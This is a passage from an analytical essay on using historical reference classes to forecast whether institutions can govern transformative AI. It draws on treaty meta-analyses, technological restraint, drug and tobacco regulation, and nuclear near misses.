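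Yudkowsky replied in the comments that people would start calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting". He proposed a test: if the new case differs from the examples more than the examples differ from one another, the speaker is drawing an analogy. This is a useful check on a list such as five arms-control treaties. It is less useful for a list of technologies such as cars, vaccines and nuclear weapons, which differ so much from one another that AI might pass the test for that reason alone. Another commenter doubted that there was a sharp line between analogy and reference class forecasting, since even treating this year as similar to the last ten is a judgement.

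A longer reply defended the term. It argued that most of the practices on Kokotajlo's list are alike in relying on patterns in past cases without a causal model of the new one. People reason badly about the causes of complicated social events, so a word that reminds them to look at patterns is useful. The reply's example was the claim, common a few years earlier, that AI had reached the intelligence of an insect and would therefore reach ours once computers were as powerful as our brains. Researchers had been making similar comparisons with insects since at least 1990, which was a reason to be suspicious even before examining the new argument.

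Later reviewers of *Taboo "Outside View"* were also reluctant to give up the distinction. One wrote that the point of avoiding a word is to find out what one means by it, and that a permanent ban goes too far. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal sensible but stood by his own. The milder proposal seems right for AI governance, provided that anyone who takes an outside view also names the class of past cases they are using. "On the outside view, institutions will cope" could mean that they coped in most of 20 listed cases, that most experts expect them to, or that disaster sounds far-fetched. Only the first meaning gives a critic specific cases to check. Muehlhauser's smaller change, from "the outside view" to "an outside view", also helps because it reminds the speaker that there are others.

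### Whether AI risk has a usable class at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that extinction caused by AI has no reference class, because it is "an event like no other". They added that this is a matter of degree, and that an estimate is more reliable the more closely the process behind the new event resembles the process behind past ones. Estimates for coin tosses are the most reliable. Car accidents come next, where the choice of data might change an estimate by perhaps 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Estimates for political events are less reliable still. Tetlock has argued that a Greek exit from the eurozone, though unprecedented in 2015, still belonged in a reference class with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions.

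Narayanan and Kapoor put extinction from AI well beyond that point. Forecasters have tried comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these cases is informative about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They accept that history can give qualitative insight, but they object to using a number to justify public policy, because they think a democratic state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who only wants a best guess could accept a weaker reference class than a legislature should.

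Much of the claim does not extend to whether institutions will respond, since legislatures handle AI bills in much the same way as other bills. By Narayanan and Kapoor's criterion, that process resembles its precedents more closely than the Greek case did. They also accept that forecasting AI milestones and economic effects is achievable and useful. A question such as whether a country will require licences for the largest AI models by 2030 therefore has a usable reference class, even if extinction has none.

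The claim applies again when we ask whether the response will work. An agency can be prompt, well funded and honest and still fail because nobody knows how to control the systems it regulates. No past agency on record faced that problem in the same form. It is also hard to forecast the danger separately from the response. A reader of the essay observed that an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike as if nobody would try to deflect it. There is no equally clean estimate for AI, because companies routinely make their systems more controllable in order to make products people will buy.

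If past cases cannot support a probability estimate for extinction, they also cannot support confidence that institutions will prevent it. Another reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could dismiss the forecasts and still maintain that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase the risk. They had promised to argue for that claim in a later essay, and they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit freedom. That rule is defensible for making policy, but it adds no support to the optimistic forecast.

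### Splitting the forecast into four parts

Some parts of the question have good precedents and others have none, so it makes sense to forecast them separately. To keep the harm from transformative AI below a stated level, institutions would ordinarily have to notice the danger, agree on rules, secure compliance and act in time. No single class of past cases suits all four steps. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, was a success at reaching agreement but a serious failure at securing compliance, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

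| Part of the forecast | Cases to include | Cases likely to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the danger | Hazards that specialists had evidence of before governments accepted it, such as asbestos | Weapons whose danger was obvious from the start |
| Agreeing on rules | Safety bills that an industry opposed, and negotiations between rival states, including those that collapsed | Treaties in force, since all of them reached agreement |
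| Securing compliance | Binding rules, grouped by how easily inspectors could detect a violation | Technical standards that firms gain from following anyway |
| Acting in time | The time from first credible warning to enforcement, including cases still unfinished | Final outcomes with no record of how long the response took |

Compliance by companies and states should be considered separately from compliance by AI systems. The record of companies and states can show how often they obey rules that make them lose money or power, but not whether a highly capable AI system would stay within the limits its developers set. The species comparison is about this second question, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest here, so a forecaster has to rely on direct evidence about AI systems.

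Whether institutions act in time depends on both how fast they respond and when dangerous AI arrives. *Radical Optionality*, a paper on preparing governments for transformative AI, assumes that such AI may arrive within ten years and that building the capacity to govern it will take years. It concludes that society must start building that capacity before the technology arrives. Past cases can test the assumption about building capacity, but estimating when dangerous AI will arrive requires forecasts of AI.

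To put the parts back together, the forecaster multiplies the probabilities, each one on the assumption that the earlier parts went well:

P(success) = P(notice) × P(agree, given notice) × P(comply, given both) × P(in time, given all three)

Leaving out the “given” can cause a large error. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all institutions are competent and pass each stage 90% of the time, while the other half pass each stage 30% of the time. Averaged over both kinds, the pass rate at every stage is 60%. Multiplying 60% by itself four times gives 13%. The correct figure is

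0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.33

or 33%, because an institution that passes the first stage is probably a competent one and so is more likely to pass the rest. Splitting the forecast carelessly therefore makes failure look more likely than it is. The formula also treats every part as necessary. If companies might keep harm low without binding rules, the forecaster has to add the chance of that separately.

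Before counting anything, the forecaster should write down the reference class for each part, the rule for including cases in it, and the classes considered and rejected. It is also worth asking someone who expects the opposite result to propose a class for the same part. If the two classes give 70% and 30%, the forecast should include both figures, because an average of 50% alone would hide how much the result depends on the choice of class.

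## Counting the successes and failures

Analysts who agree on every fact about a case can still score it differently because they define success differently. Under the strictest standard in common use, institutions succeed only if they prevent serious harm from a technology. A looser standard also counts cases in which they reduced the harm after people had died. The loosest requires only that they adopted a rule.

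### Cars and aircraft

Cars are the usual example of harm reduced after deaths. American federal statistics give two measures of the improvement:

| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 24.1 | 12 |
| 1966 | 5.5 | 26 |
| 2019 | 1.1 | 11 |

American roads became more than twenty times safer per mile driven in a century. But because Americans drove so much more, the risk per person more than doubled and then fell back to roughly where it started. Deaths per mile is the right measure for judging whether driving became safer, while deaths per person is better for judging how much harm cars do. The same choice of measure will arise with AI, since total harm can grow while each use becomes safer.

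It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from national regulation. Congress passed the first national law on vehicle safety standards in 1966. The death rate per mile fell by about 3% a year on average both in the 45 years before that law and in the 53 years after it. States licensed drivers and policed the roads before 1966, so the early decline was partly a result of governance too, but better roads and more experienced drivers also helped. The rate had stopped falling in the early 1960s and was rising slowly, which is some evidence that the law helped.

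Seat belts are a clearer example of what a rule can achieve and how long that can take. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, lists them with building codes and pesticide regulation as cases where governance supported innovation and public trust. A belt cuts a front-seat passenger's risk of dying in a crash by nearly half. The federal government required belts in new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one American in seven wore one. In 1984 New York became the first state to require people to wear them, and by 2019 about nine in ten Americans did. Anyone who counted the 1968 rule itself as a success would have done so long before most people benefited from it.

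Aviation improved even more. The statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague calculated that airlines worldwide had one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Investigators study each crash, and regulators then require changes to aircraft, training or air traffic control. This method works very well, but it depends on crashes happening first. In 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people, and two years later Congress created a federal aviation agency with authority over the whole airspace. Safety can also get worse. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the American regulator had left much of the safety assessment to the manufacturer.

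### Thalidomide

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957 and withdrew it in November 1961, after doctors linked it to birth defects. By then pregnant women in dozens of countries had taken it, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations.

The United States largely escaped the harm. An application to sell the drug reached the Food and Drug Administration in 1960 and went to a new reviewer, Frances Kelsey. Under the law of the time, the company could start selling after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and kept sending the application back as incomplete until the news arrived from Germany. Doctors had meanwhile given samples to about 20,000 Americans in supposed trials, and the agency counted 17 affected births.

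By the strictest standard, American regulators succeeded with thalidomide and West German ones failed. However, Kelsey could require safety evidence only because of a 1938 law, which Congress passed after a badly made medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. The narrow escape from thalidomide then led Congress to tighten the rules again. From 1962, companies had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could no longer sell it just because the agency had failed to object in time. The same story can therefore illustrate prevention, failure, or reform after a disaster, and anyone who cites drug regulation as a precedent for AI should say which they mean.

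### The Biological Weapons Convention

If adopting a rule is enough to count as success, the Biological Weapons Convention succeeded in 1975, when it came into force. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union was one of the three depositary governments for the Biological Weapons Convention. At about the time it signed, it also began a major expansion of its biological weapons programme, much of it hidden within a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted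 in 1992 that the programme had existed.

An analyst in 1978 would therefore have had good reason to call the treaty a success. The evidence took about twenty years to come out, which suggests treating the score of any recent agreement without inspections as provisional.

The number of deaths is also a misleading measure of the treaty's success. Biological weapons have killed very few people since 1975, which would meet even the strictest standard, but the treaty was probably not the main reason, because it did not stop the Soviet Union from making the weapons. Something else must have helped to keep the Soviet Union from using them. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay by Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts, notes that no country openly has a biological weapons programme today, and that the taboo against the weapons is among the strongest there are. The taboo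 may deserve some of the credit, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from making the weapons in secret.

Governments have not closed the gap. The United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections in 2001. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 legal study, proposes using the existing treaty as a basis for requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. It predicts that getting countries to agree on new obligations will be difficult.

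### What 224 studies of treaties found

Single cases cannot show how often agreements work. The most systematic attempt to find out is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by the legal scholar Steven Hoffman, the epidemiologist Mathieu Poirier and colleagues. They looked for every study that had measured the effects of a treaty between more than two countries. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier recalls that they searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, about 82 of which had enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

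The studies measured very different things, such as trade, pollution and child labour. To combine them, the team converted each result to a common scale called a Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. If a treaty had no effect, a Z above 2 or below −2 would occur only about one time in twenty. The team pooled these scores for each policy area and tested whether treaties with particular features had better results.

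Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant effect in the intended direction for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. In studies of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, joining was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which aimed to lower trade barriers, was by contrast associated with less child labour.

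Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency requirements made no detectable difference. Trade and finance treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to do better, and effects looked larger when measured from a treaty's signing than from its entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the attention and contact between governments during negotiations may matter more than the legal obligations that follow.

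These comparisons deserve some trust because the researchers chose the categories before seeing the results. Their published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, already included comparisons by policy area, enforcement mechanism and number of countries. Evidence from within countries also lends some support to the enforcement finding. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, reports larger effects from inspections that led to penalties than from inspections or advice without them. However, the only randomised trial of enforcement and compliance efforts in the review found no effect.

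But the study's headline is stronger than its evidence, partly because it measures success with Z-statistics, which combine the size of an effect with the precision of its measurement. Suppose, with invented figures, that one treaty raises trade by 2% with a standard error of half a percentage point, and another cuts pollution by 30% with a standard error of 20 points. The first has a Z of 4 and the second a Z of 1.5, so the first looks like the clear success, although the second may have done far more good. Some of the advantage of trade treaties could come from better data, because governments record trade between every pair of countries every year, whereas researchers studying a security treaty may have only a handful of countries and few events to count. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many of the other treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied", and those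 two possibilities have very different implications for a new treaty.

Countries also choose which treaties to join. *Overstated Gains?* (Ptashkina 2025) corrected for this in trade agreements and found smaller effects on trade than earlier estimates. The remaining effects appeared gradually, which fits poorly with the idea that most of a treaty's benefit comes around the time of signing. Human rights treaties, by contrast, may look more harmful than they are because of which governments sign them. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments join to win diplomatic approval and face few consequences for breaking the treaties. Enforcement may also look more effective than it is if governments accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey.

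Other scholars judge treaties by more than their measured average effects. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* treats the World Health Organization's tobacco control treaty as a success, partly because countries can cite it when companies challenge their tobacco laws, as Uruguay did. A comparison of smoking rates between members and non-members can't easily capture that kind of help. Selin and Selin (2026), in *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement*, argue that evaluating a treaty is itself a political process, which members use to learn and to hold one another to account. If so, governments have a say in what counts as success while also having an interest in the answer.

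The 53 treaties are a tiny share of the more than 250,000 that exist, and they are the ones researchers found both worthwhile and feasible to study. An average over a policy area can also hide an exception such as the ozone treaty. Even so, the result should make people more cautious about a treaty on AI safety, which would probably have more in common with security and environmental treaties than with trade deals. If governments sign one with no penalty for breaking it, that should only slightly raise the estimated chance that they will limit the harm.

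### Technologies that people decided not to build

Treaties are only one way to stop a technology. Governments, companies and scientists have sometimes decided not to develop or use a technology that somebody had reason to want, a decision called technological restraint. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has collected examples because many people assume that such decisions almost never happen. His list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which need much more analysis. It includes subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how far it might carry over to advanced AI.

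*Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas's essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, gives examples of technologies that countries abandoned or never built. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a nuclear bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on weapons that would scatter radioactive dust. A Soviet committee stopped an early version of the internet. Countries abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

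The nuclear programmes are the most useful entry because their total number can be estimated. Nine countries have nuclear weapons now, so if each accounts for one programme, between 71% and 76% of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. There is no comparable percentage for the rest of the list because Maas collected cases of restraint but not the technologies that people had reason to fear and built anyway. A total of 160 successes would be impressive out of 200 decisions about whether to build such technologies, but much less so out of 20,000. The list may also be too short, since many abandoned projects left no public record.

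Some of the cases do not involve restraint in the usual sense. Weavers worked for about five thousand years without the flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up weaving, apparently because nobody thought of it. Poor batteries are a more obvious explanation for the decline of early electric cars than the one in Maas's essay, which is that people saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Other abandoned technologies also had practical drawbacks. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and very expensive, and it is hard to see what military use Teller's bomb would have had that smaller ones lacked. If people give up only technologies that do not work or are not worth the money, the record gives little reason to expect them to give up AI.

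Maas accepts that this explains some cases but argues that people apply the explanation too freely, because it is easy to assume that a dropped project could never have worked. In a few cases, the decision to stop seems to have reflected real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. To identify these cases, a historian can ask whether anyone with the money to go ahead still wanted to when the decision was made, and whether others later built the technology and benefited from it. Nuclear weapons clearly pass the second test. Several countries built them and valued them enough to keep them, so a lack of usefulness cannot be the whole reason others stopped. But some of the countries that stopped had an ally's nuclear protection and others lacked the means to continue, so not every decision was a sacrifice.

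AI Impacts looked for cases in which the temptation was large. Heninger studied three for the group, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* compares them. The estimates of what people gave up are rough, and some of them, from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, span a factor of ten:

| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
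| Cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups, which also blocked research |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year in some countries | Bans, costly safety rules and public opposition after accidents |
| Infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives | Ethical norms and the review boards that enforce them |

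The first case, a form of geoengineering, involves a circular argument. Large countries hold back because nobody has shown the method to be safe, and nobody has shown this because opponents have stopped the experiments. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at only $1–10 billion a year. Members of a review board have a strong reason to refuse the vaccine trials, because they can expect blame if a volunteer dies and little credit if a vaccine arrives a month sooner. People who oversee nuclear safety have a similar incentive. Until 2023, American companies had completed no reactor begun after 1978, and AI Impacts attributes a tenfold rise in construction costs to safety oversight.

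That figure matters to the objection about profit. If the rules caused most of the cost, governance made the reactors unprofitable, and the case is a real example of restraint. If the cost would have risen anyway, it is an ordinary business failure. AI Impacts' biggest reason to question all three cases is a related one. Society would have gained a great deal, but it is unclear who could have collected the money. Cleaner air from a nuclear plant benefits people who never pay the owner, and a drug company may earn little extra from a vaccine that arrives a month earlier. AI companies expect to collect much more of what AI is worth, so their temptation may be stronger than any in the table. A reader of *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* similarly argued that a company can train an AI system, put it into use and recover the cost within a few years, which makes it harder to win political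 support for strict rules.

Heninger's own conclusion is fairly modest. AI Impacts points out that most technologies never face a ban and that successful bans take a concerted effort. Most of the evidence also concerns pauses of around fifty years.

These cases show that institutions can stop a valuable technology, but not that they choose the right technologies to stop. The summary of the three studies calls public support for current nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken", because the alternative to a reactor has often been a coal plant that kills more people. Evidence that institutions can stop a technology may encourage someone who wants AI development to stop, but it is less reassuring for someone who hopes for careful regulation that keeps most of the benefits.

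Also, even if each programme is likely to show restraint, the chance that all of them will may be low. Suppose ten organisations could each build a dangerous AI system, and each independently has a 75% chance of deciding against it. The chance that all ten decide against it is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. A binding agreement or a shared scare would make the decisions depend on one another and could raise that chance considerably. AI Impacts notes that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the number of plants or weapons, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. In that case, matching the degree of control achieved over nuclear power would not be enough.

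### Early warnings and late action

In the clearest failures, people had evidence of harm and governments took decades to act on it. Bommasani and colleagues discuss two such cases in which companies concealed or disputed the evidence.

British and American researchers published large studies linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In 1954 the main American tobacco companies disputed the link in full-page advertisements in hundreds of newspapers and promised to fund research of their own. Congress required a warning on cigarette packets in 1965 but also stopped the states from requiring stronger ones. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the industry drowned out independent research at the moments when policy was being decided, and that weak federal rules then overrode firmer action by the states. The share of American adults who smoke eventually fell, from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in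 2022, but tobacco still kills more than seven million people a year worldwide.

Energy companies' own scientists forecast global warming. In 2023, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes found that 63% to 83% of the projections that Exxon's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 were accurate. The company meanwhile stressed the uncertainty in public. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should draw on an industry's expertise but have independent experts verify its claims. They explicitly avoid suggesting that AI companies have the same motives as oil and tobacco companies. They observe that many AI developers have published safety frameworks, but add that it remains to be seen whether the companies will live up to them.

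Better access to company files would not have been enough for either smoking or climate change. The main studies of smoking appeared in medical journals from 1950. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences warned in 1979 of substantial warming, and governments adopted a climate treaty in 1992 but let emissions keep rising. Companies made doubt easier to maintain, but legislators who had the evidence also faced political pressure from voters who smoked and drove, and from industries that paid taxes. If that pressure was the main obstacle, rules that force AI companies to disclose what they know will help less than the two cases suggest.

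The internet is an example of neglect without much concealment. Bommasani and colleagues cite researchers who warned in 1976 that existing operating systems were very hard to secure. In 1988 a graduate student released a program meant to count the machines on the internet but lost control of it, and within a day it had disabled or slowed 5–10% of them. The courts punished the student, but the weaknesses remained and became much harder to remove once businesses depended on the network.

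The European Environment Agency collected a longer series of such histories in *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harming workers. Britain first regulated the dust in 1931 and banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. Five workers died in 1924 at a New Jersey plant making the lead additive for petrol, and scientists warned the following year that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public. The United States started to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

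The agency picked these cases for their lessons, so we cannot use them to estimate how often governments respond late. The collection may also leave out warnings that turned out to be wrong. The second volume partly addresses this concern. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms, and judged that regulators had clearly acted against a nonexistent risk in only four. In many of the others, the risk was real or still uncertain. Hansen and Tickner favour precaution, so a less sympathetic reviewer might have found more. We also don't know from their review how often a timely response worked so well that nobody wrote a history of it.

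These failures also have a weakness as evidence about AI. Asbestos and lead did their damage slowly, to people who mostly did not know the cause, while the benefits were immediate and easy to see. That pattern fits some harms from AI, such as a gradual effect on children's development, much better than a sudden attack on a power grid. Governments might respond faster once a harm is visible and frightening, as Congress did after thalidomide, but they can't do so before then.

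### Scoring the cases under all three standards

The table applies the three standards to eleven cases. A case counts as prevention only if governance plausibly kept known deaths and serious injuries below 1,000. The middle column shows whether the harm fell substantially after many people had died or been seriously injured, and the last shows whether a government or international body adopted a rule.

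| Case | Harm prevented? | Harm reduced after deaths? | Rule adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road travel, United States | No | Yes per mile, though not per person since 1921 | Yes |
| Airline travel, worldwide | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thalidomide, United States | Yes | Little harm to reduce | Yes |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | No | Yes, by withdrawing the drug | Yes, but a full reform only in 1976 |
| Biological weapons since 1975 | Not shown: few known deaths, but a huge secret programme | Little known harm to reduce | Yes |
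| Smoking, United States | No | Yes, over decades | Yes |
| Fossil fuels and climate, worldwide | No | No | Yes |
| Asbestos, Britain | No | Partly: people exposed long ago are still dying | Yes |
| Leaded petrol, worldwide | No | Yes, after almost a century | Yes |
| Reactor accidents, United States | Yes, but with more deaths from coal | Little harm to reduce | Yes |
| Geoengineering with particles | Yes, so far | No harm yet | No general ban |

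If any case that involves a rule counts as a success, the success rate is ten of eleven, or 91%. Institutions clearly reduced the harm in five of the seven cases with many earlier deaths or injuries, or 71%, and prevented it in three of the eleven, or 27%. These figures are not base rates for AI, because the cases were chosen only to illustrate the standards. The gap between 91% and 27% comes entirely from the definition of success, and it is large enough to account for much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists who cite the same history.

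The standard should depend on the harm. AI systems that help criminals commit fraud, or that treat job applicants unfairly, will hurt people before the rules are right, and legislators can then improve the rules as they did for cars. The middle column is a fair guide to such harms, but it is of little use for a disaster that nobody could repair, such as a permanent loss of control over highly capable AI. For that kind of harm, only the first column counts. In each of its three successes, somebody could refuse before the technology came into wide use, whether a drug reviewer, a licensing authority, or the scientists whose support an experiment needed.

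## Correcting the record for luck, survival and missing cases

Even an honest count of successes and failures can mislead. An institution may have escaped disaster by luck, a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to count it, and many relevant decisions never enter the record.

### Two nuclear near misses

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and people who think AI can be governed often treat this as their best example. But in *Too Close for Comfort*, a report for the London think tank Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) list 13 near misses between 1962 and 2002, incidents in which they judge that states came close to using nuclear weapons.

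One happened on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when American ships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59. They dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. Washington had told Moscow what the charges meant, but nobody had told the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who was carrying at least one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, gives the fullest account. B-59 surfaced that night with flat batteries, and American planes flew low over it, shining searchlights and firing cannon past it. Savitsky thought war had begun and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were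 signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

The details are uncertain. The commander of another submarine told the stairway story in 2012. Arkhipov gave a public talk about that night in 1997, but he left out his own role and avoided discussing the nuclear torpedo. Lewis and colleagues rely partly on another officer's memoir, in which Savitsky threatens to fire while still under water, and they report that a launch from B-59 required three senior officers to agree. Which account is right affects whether the outcome should be credited to a safeguard, the three-officer rule, or to the luck of a blocked stairway.

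The other famous case happened on the night of 25 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, was covering someone else's shift. He was supposed to report an attack immediately, since the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. But Petrov thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and the system could not detect any missile trails. He reported a false alarm, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later suggested that reflected sunlight had misled the satellite.

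### Luck or layered safeguards

Weiner (2023) describes a common view that deterrence "fails safe", meaning that when something goes wrong, cooler heads prevail, technical safeguards work, and leaders choose not to launch. The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report, thinks this view mistakes luck for control. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argued that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he added that research on nuclear weapons has a "survivability bias".

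Scott Sagan had reached a similar conclusion in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and false alarms in the American nuclear forces. He argued that such complicated organisations will have serious accidents however hard they try to avoid them, and that adding safeguards can create new dangers. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, where it had been circling to watch for a Soviet attack on an early-warning radar station. If a bomb had exploded in the crash, it could have looked like the attack the bomber was there to detect.

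Others think the danger has been exaggerated. Tertrais (2017), in *“On The Brink”—Really?*, reviewed the same kind of incidents and argued that none since the Second World War had come close to nuclear war. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, wrote that there had arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis. President Kennedy put the chance of war in that crisis at "between one in three and even", but Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, questions how serious even that threat was. The peaceful outcome cannot settle the matter, because a crisis with a one-in-three chance of war ends peacefully 67% of the time and one with a one-in-a-hundred chance 99% of the time, so the outcome favours the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.5.

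Two American false alarms support the case for safeguards. In November 1979, an exercise tape fed data about a simulated Soviet attack into the missile warning system, and officers discovered the mistake by checking a separate radar network. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another warning. A general called Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, to say that 220 missiles were coming, then called back to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from informing President Carter when he learned in a third call that no other system had detected any missiles. Independent sensors exist to catch such errors, and they did so both times, although it is alarming that the second warning got so far.

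The best way to judge between the two views is to check whether each incident was stopped by something designed to stop it. The 1979 and 1980 incidents were. Petrov's case is mixed. The Soviet system had a person at that point in the chain, but he went against protocol, and Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that someone above him might have reached the same conclusion. B-59 looks more like luck, even if the rule about three officers was real, because the brigade had four submarines and Arkhipov could have been on any of them.

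### How many near misses each view predicts

Both views predict near misses, so the near misses that happened do not show which view is right. The views differ on how many last-minute escapes to expect for every war.

If a system has four safeguards and each independently stops nine errors in ten, one error in 10,000 leads to war, and the last safeguard stops nine errors for every one that gets through. If the first safeguard is just as good but each of the others stops only half of what reaches it, because the same panic or bad data misleads everyone, one error in 80 leads to war, and the last safeguard stops only one error for every one that gets through. These numbers are invented, but they show why a long list of last-minute escapes is mixed evidence. If many incidents reached the final safeguard and none got past it, that safeguard is probably strong, even if the earlier ones let many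 errors through.

We can do a rough check with the 13 incidents in the Chatham House list if we treat them as independent and equally dangerous. If each had a 50% chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of getting through all 13 without it would be about 1 in 8,000. With a 10% chance each it would be 25%, and with a 1% chance each it would be 88%. We can therefore reject the 50% figure. But 10% remains quite possible, and if it is right, there was a three-in-four chance of at least one nuclear use and we have been lucky.

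The list is also incomplete. A commenter on *the chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, an online post, counted ten known close calls: six mainly American, three mainly Soviet or Russian, and one involving both countries. The other nuclear states probably had close calls too, but are better at keeping them secret. Even in the United States the archives are difficult to search, and Sagan thought the cases he had found were probably "just the tip of the iceberg". The Chatham House list includes British, Israeli, Indian and Pakistani incidents, partly because it counts crises in which leaders considered using nuclear weapons or prepared to do so.

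Finding more near misses would affect the estimate in two ways. If there were really 40, danger would have arisen about three times as often as the list suggests, but each incident would also look less dangerous, since with a 10% risk in each, the chance of surviving all 40 is only 1.5%. The political scientist Andrew Bennett suggests that a more complete list could help set a lower bound on nuclear risk. It could certainly set a lower bound on how often things go wrong, but to estimate the risk of war we also need to know how likely each incident was to escalate, and we can't learn that from a longer list.

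Luck matters most when there are few cases. Across hundreds of drug approvals, good and bad luck should roughly even out, so the base rate needs little correction. But there was only one Cold War, and its peaceful outcome should count as less than a full success if historians think it could easily have gone otherwise. A single failure should likewise count as less than a full failure, because even a very good regulator will occasionally be unlucky.

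### The anthropic shadow

Our own past could never include a catastrophe that killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate the risk of such catastrophes from how often similar events have happened will therefore systematically underestimate it. The paper mainly covers asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but the argument also seems to apply to nuclear war.

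In their model, a catastrophe strikes in each period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. People who are still around to study their history will typically find fewer catastrophes than P would suggest, because histories with many catastrophes usually end early. The true rate exceeds the rate that survivors typically see by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

An earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), describes a similar model with an "anthropic overconfidence parameter". If the chance of a catastrophe in each period (P) is 0.5 and the chance of surviving one (Q) is 0.1, the parameter is 5.5. Catastrophes strike in half of all periods, but survivors typically find them in only one period out of eleven. As Q approaches zero, the parameter grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history should give us no confidence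 about events that would certainly kill everyone.

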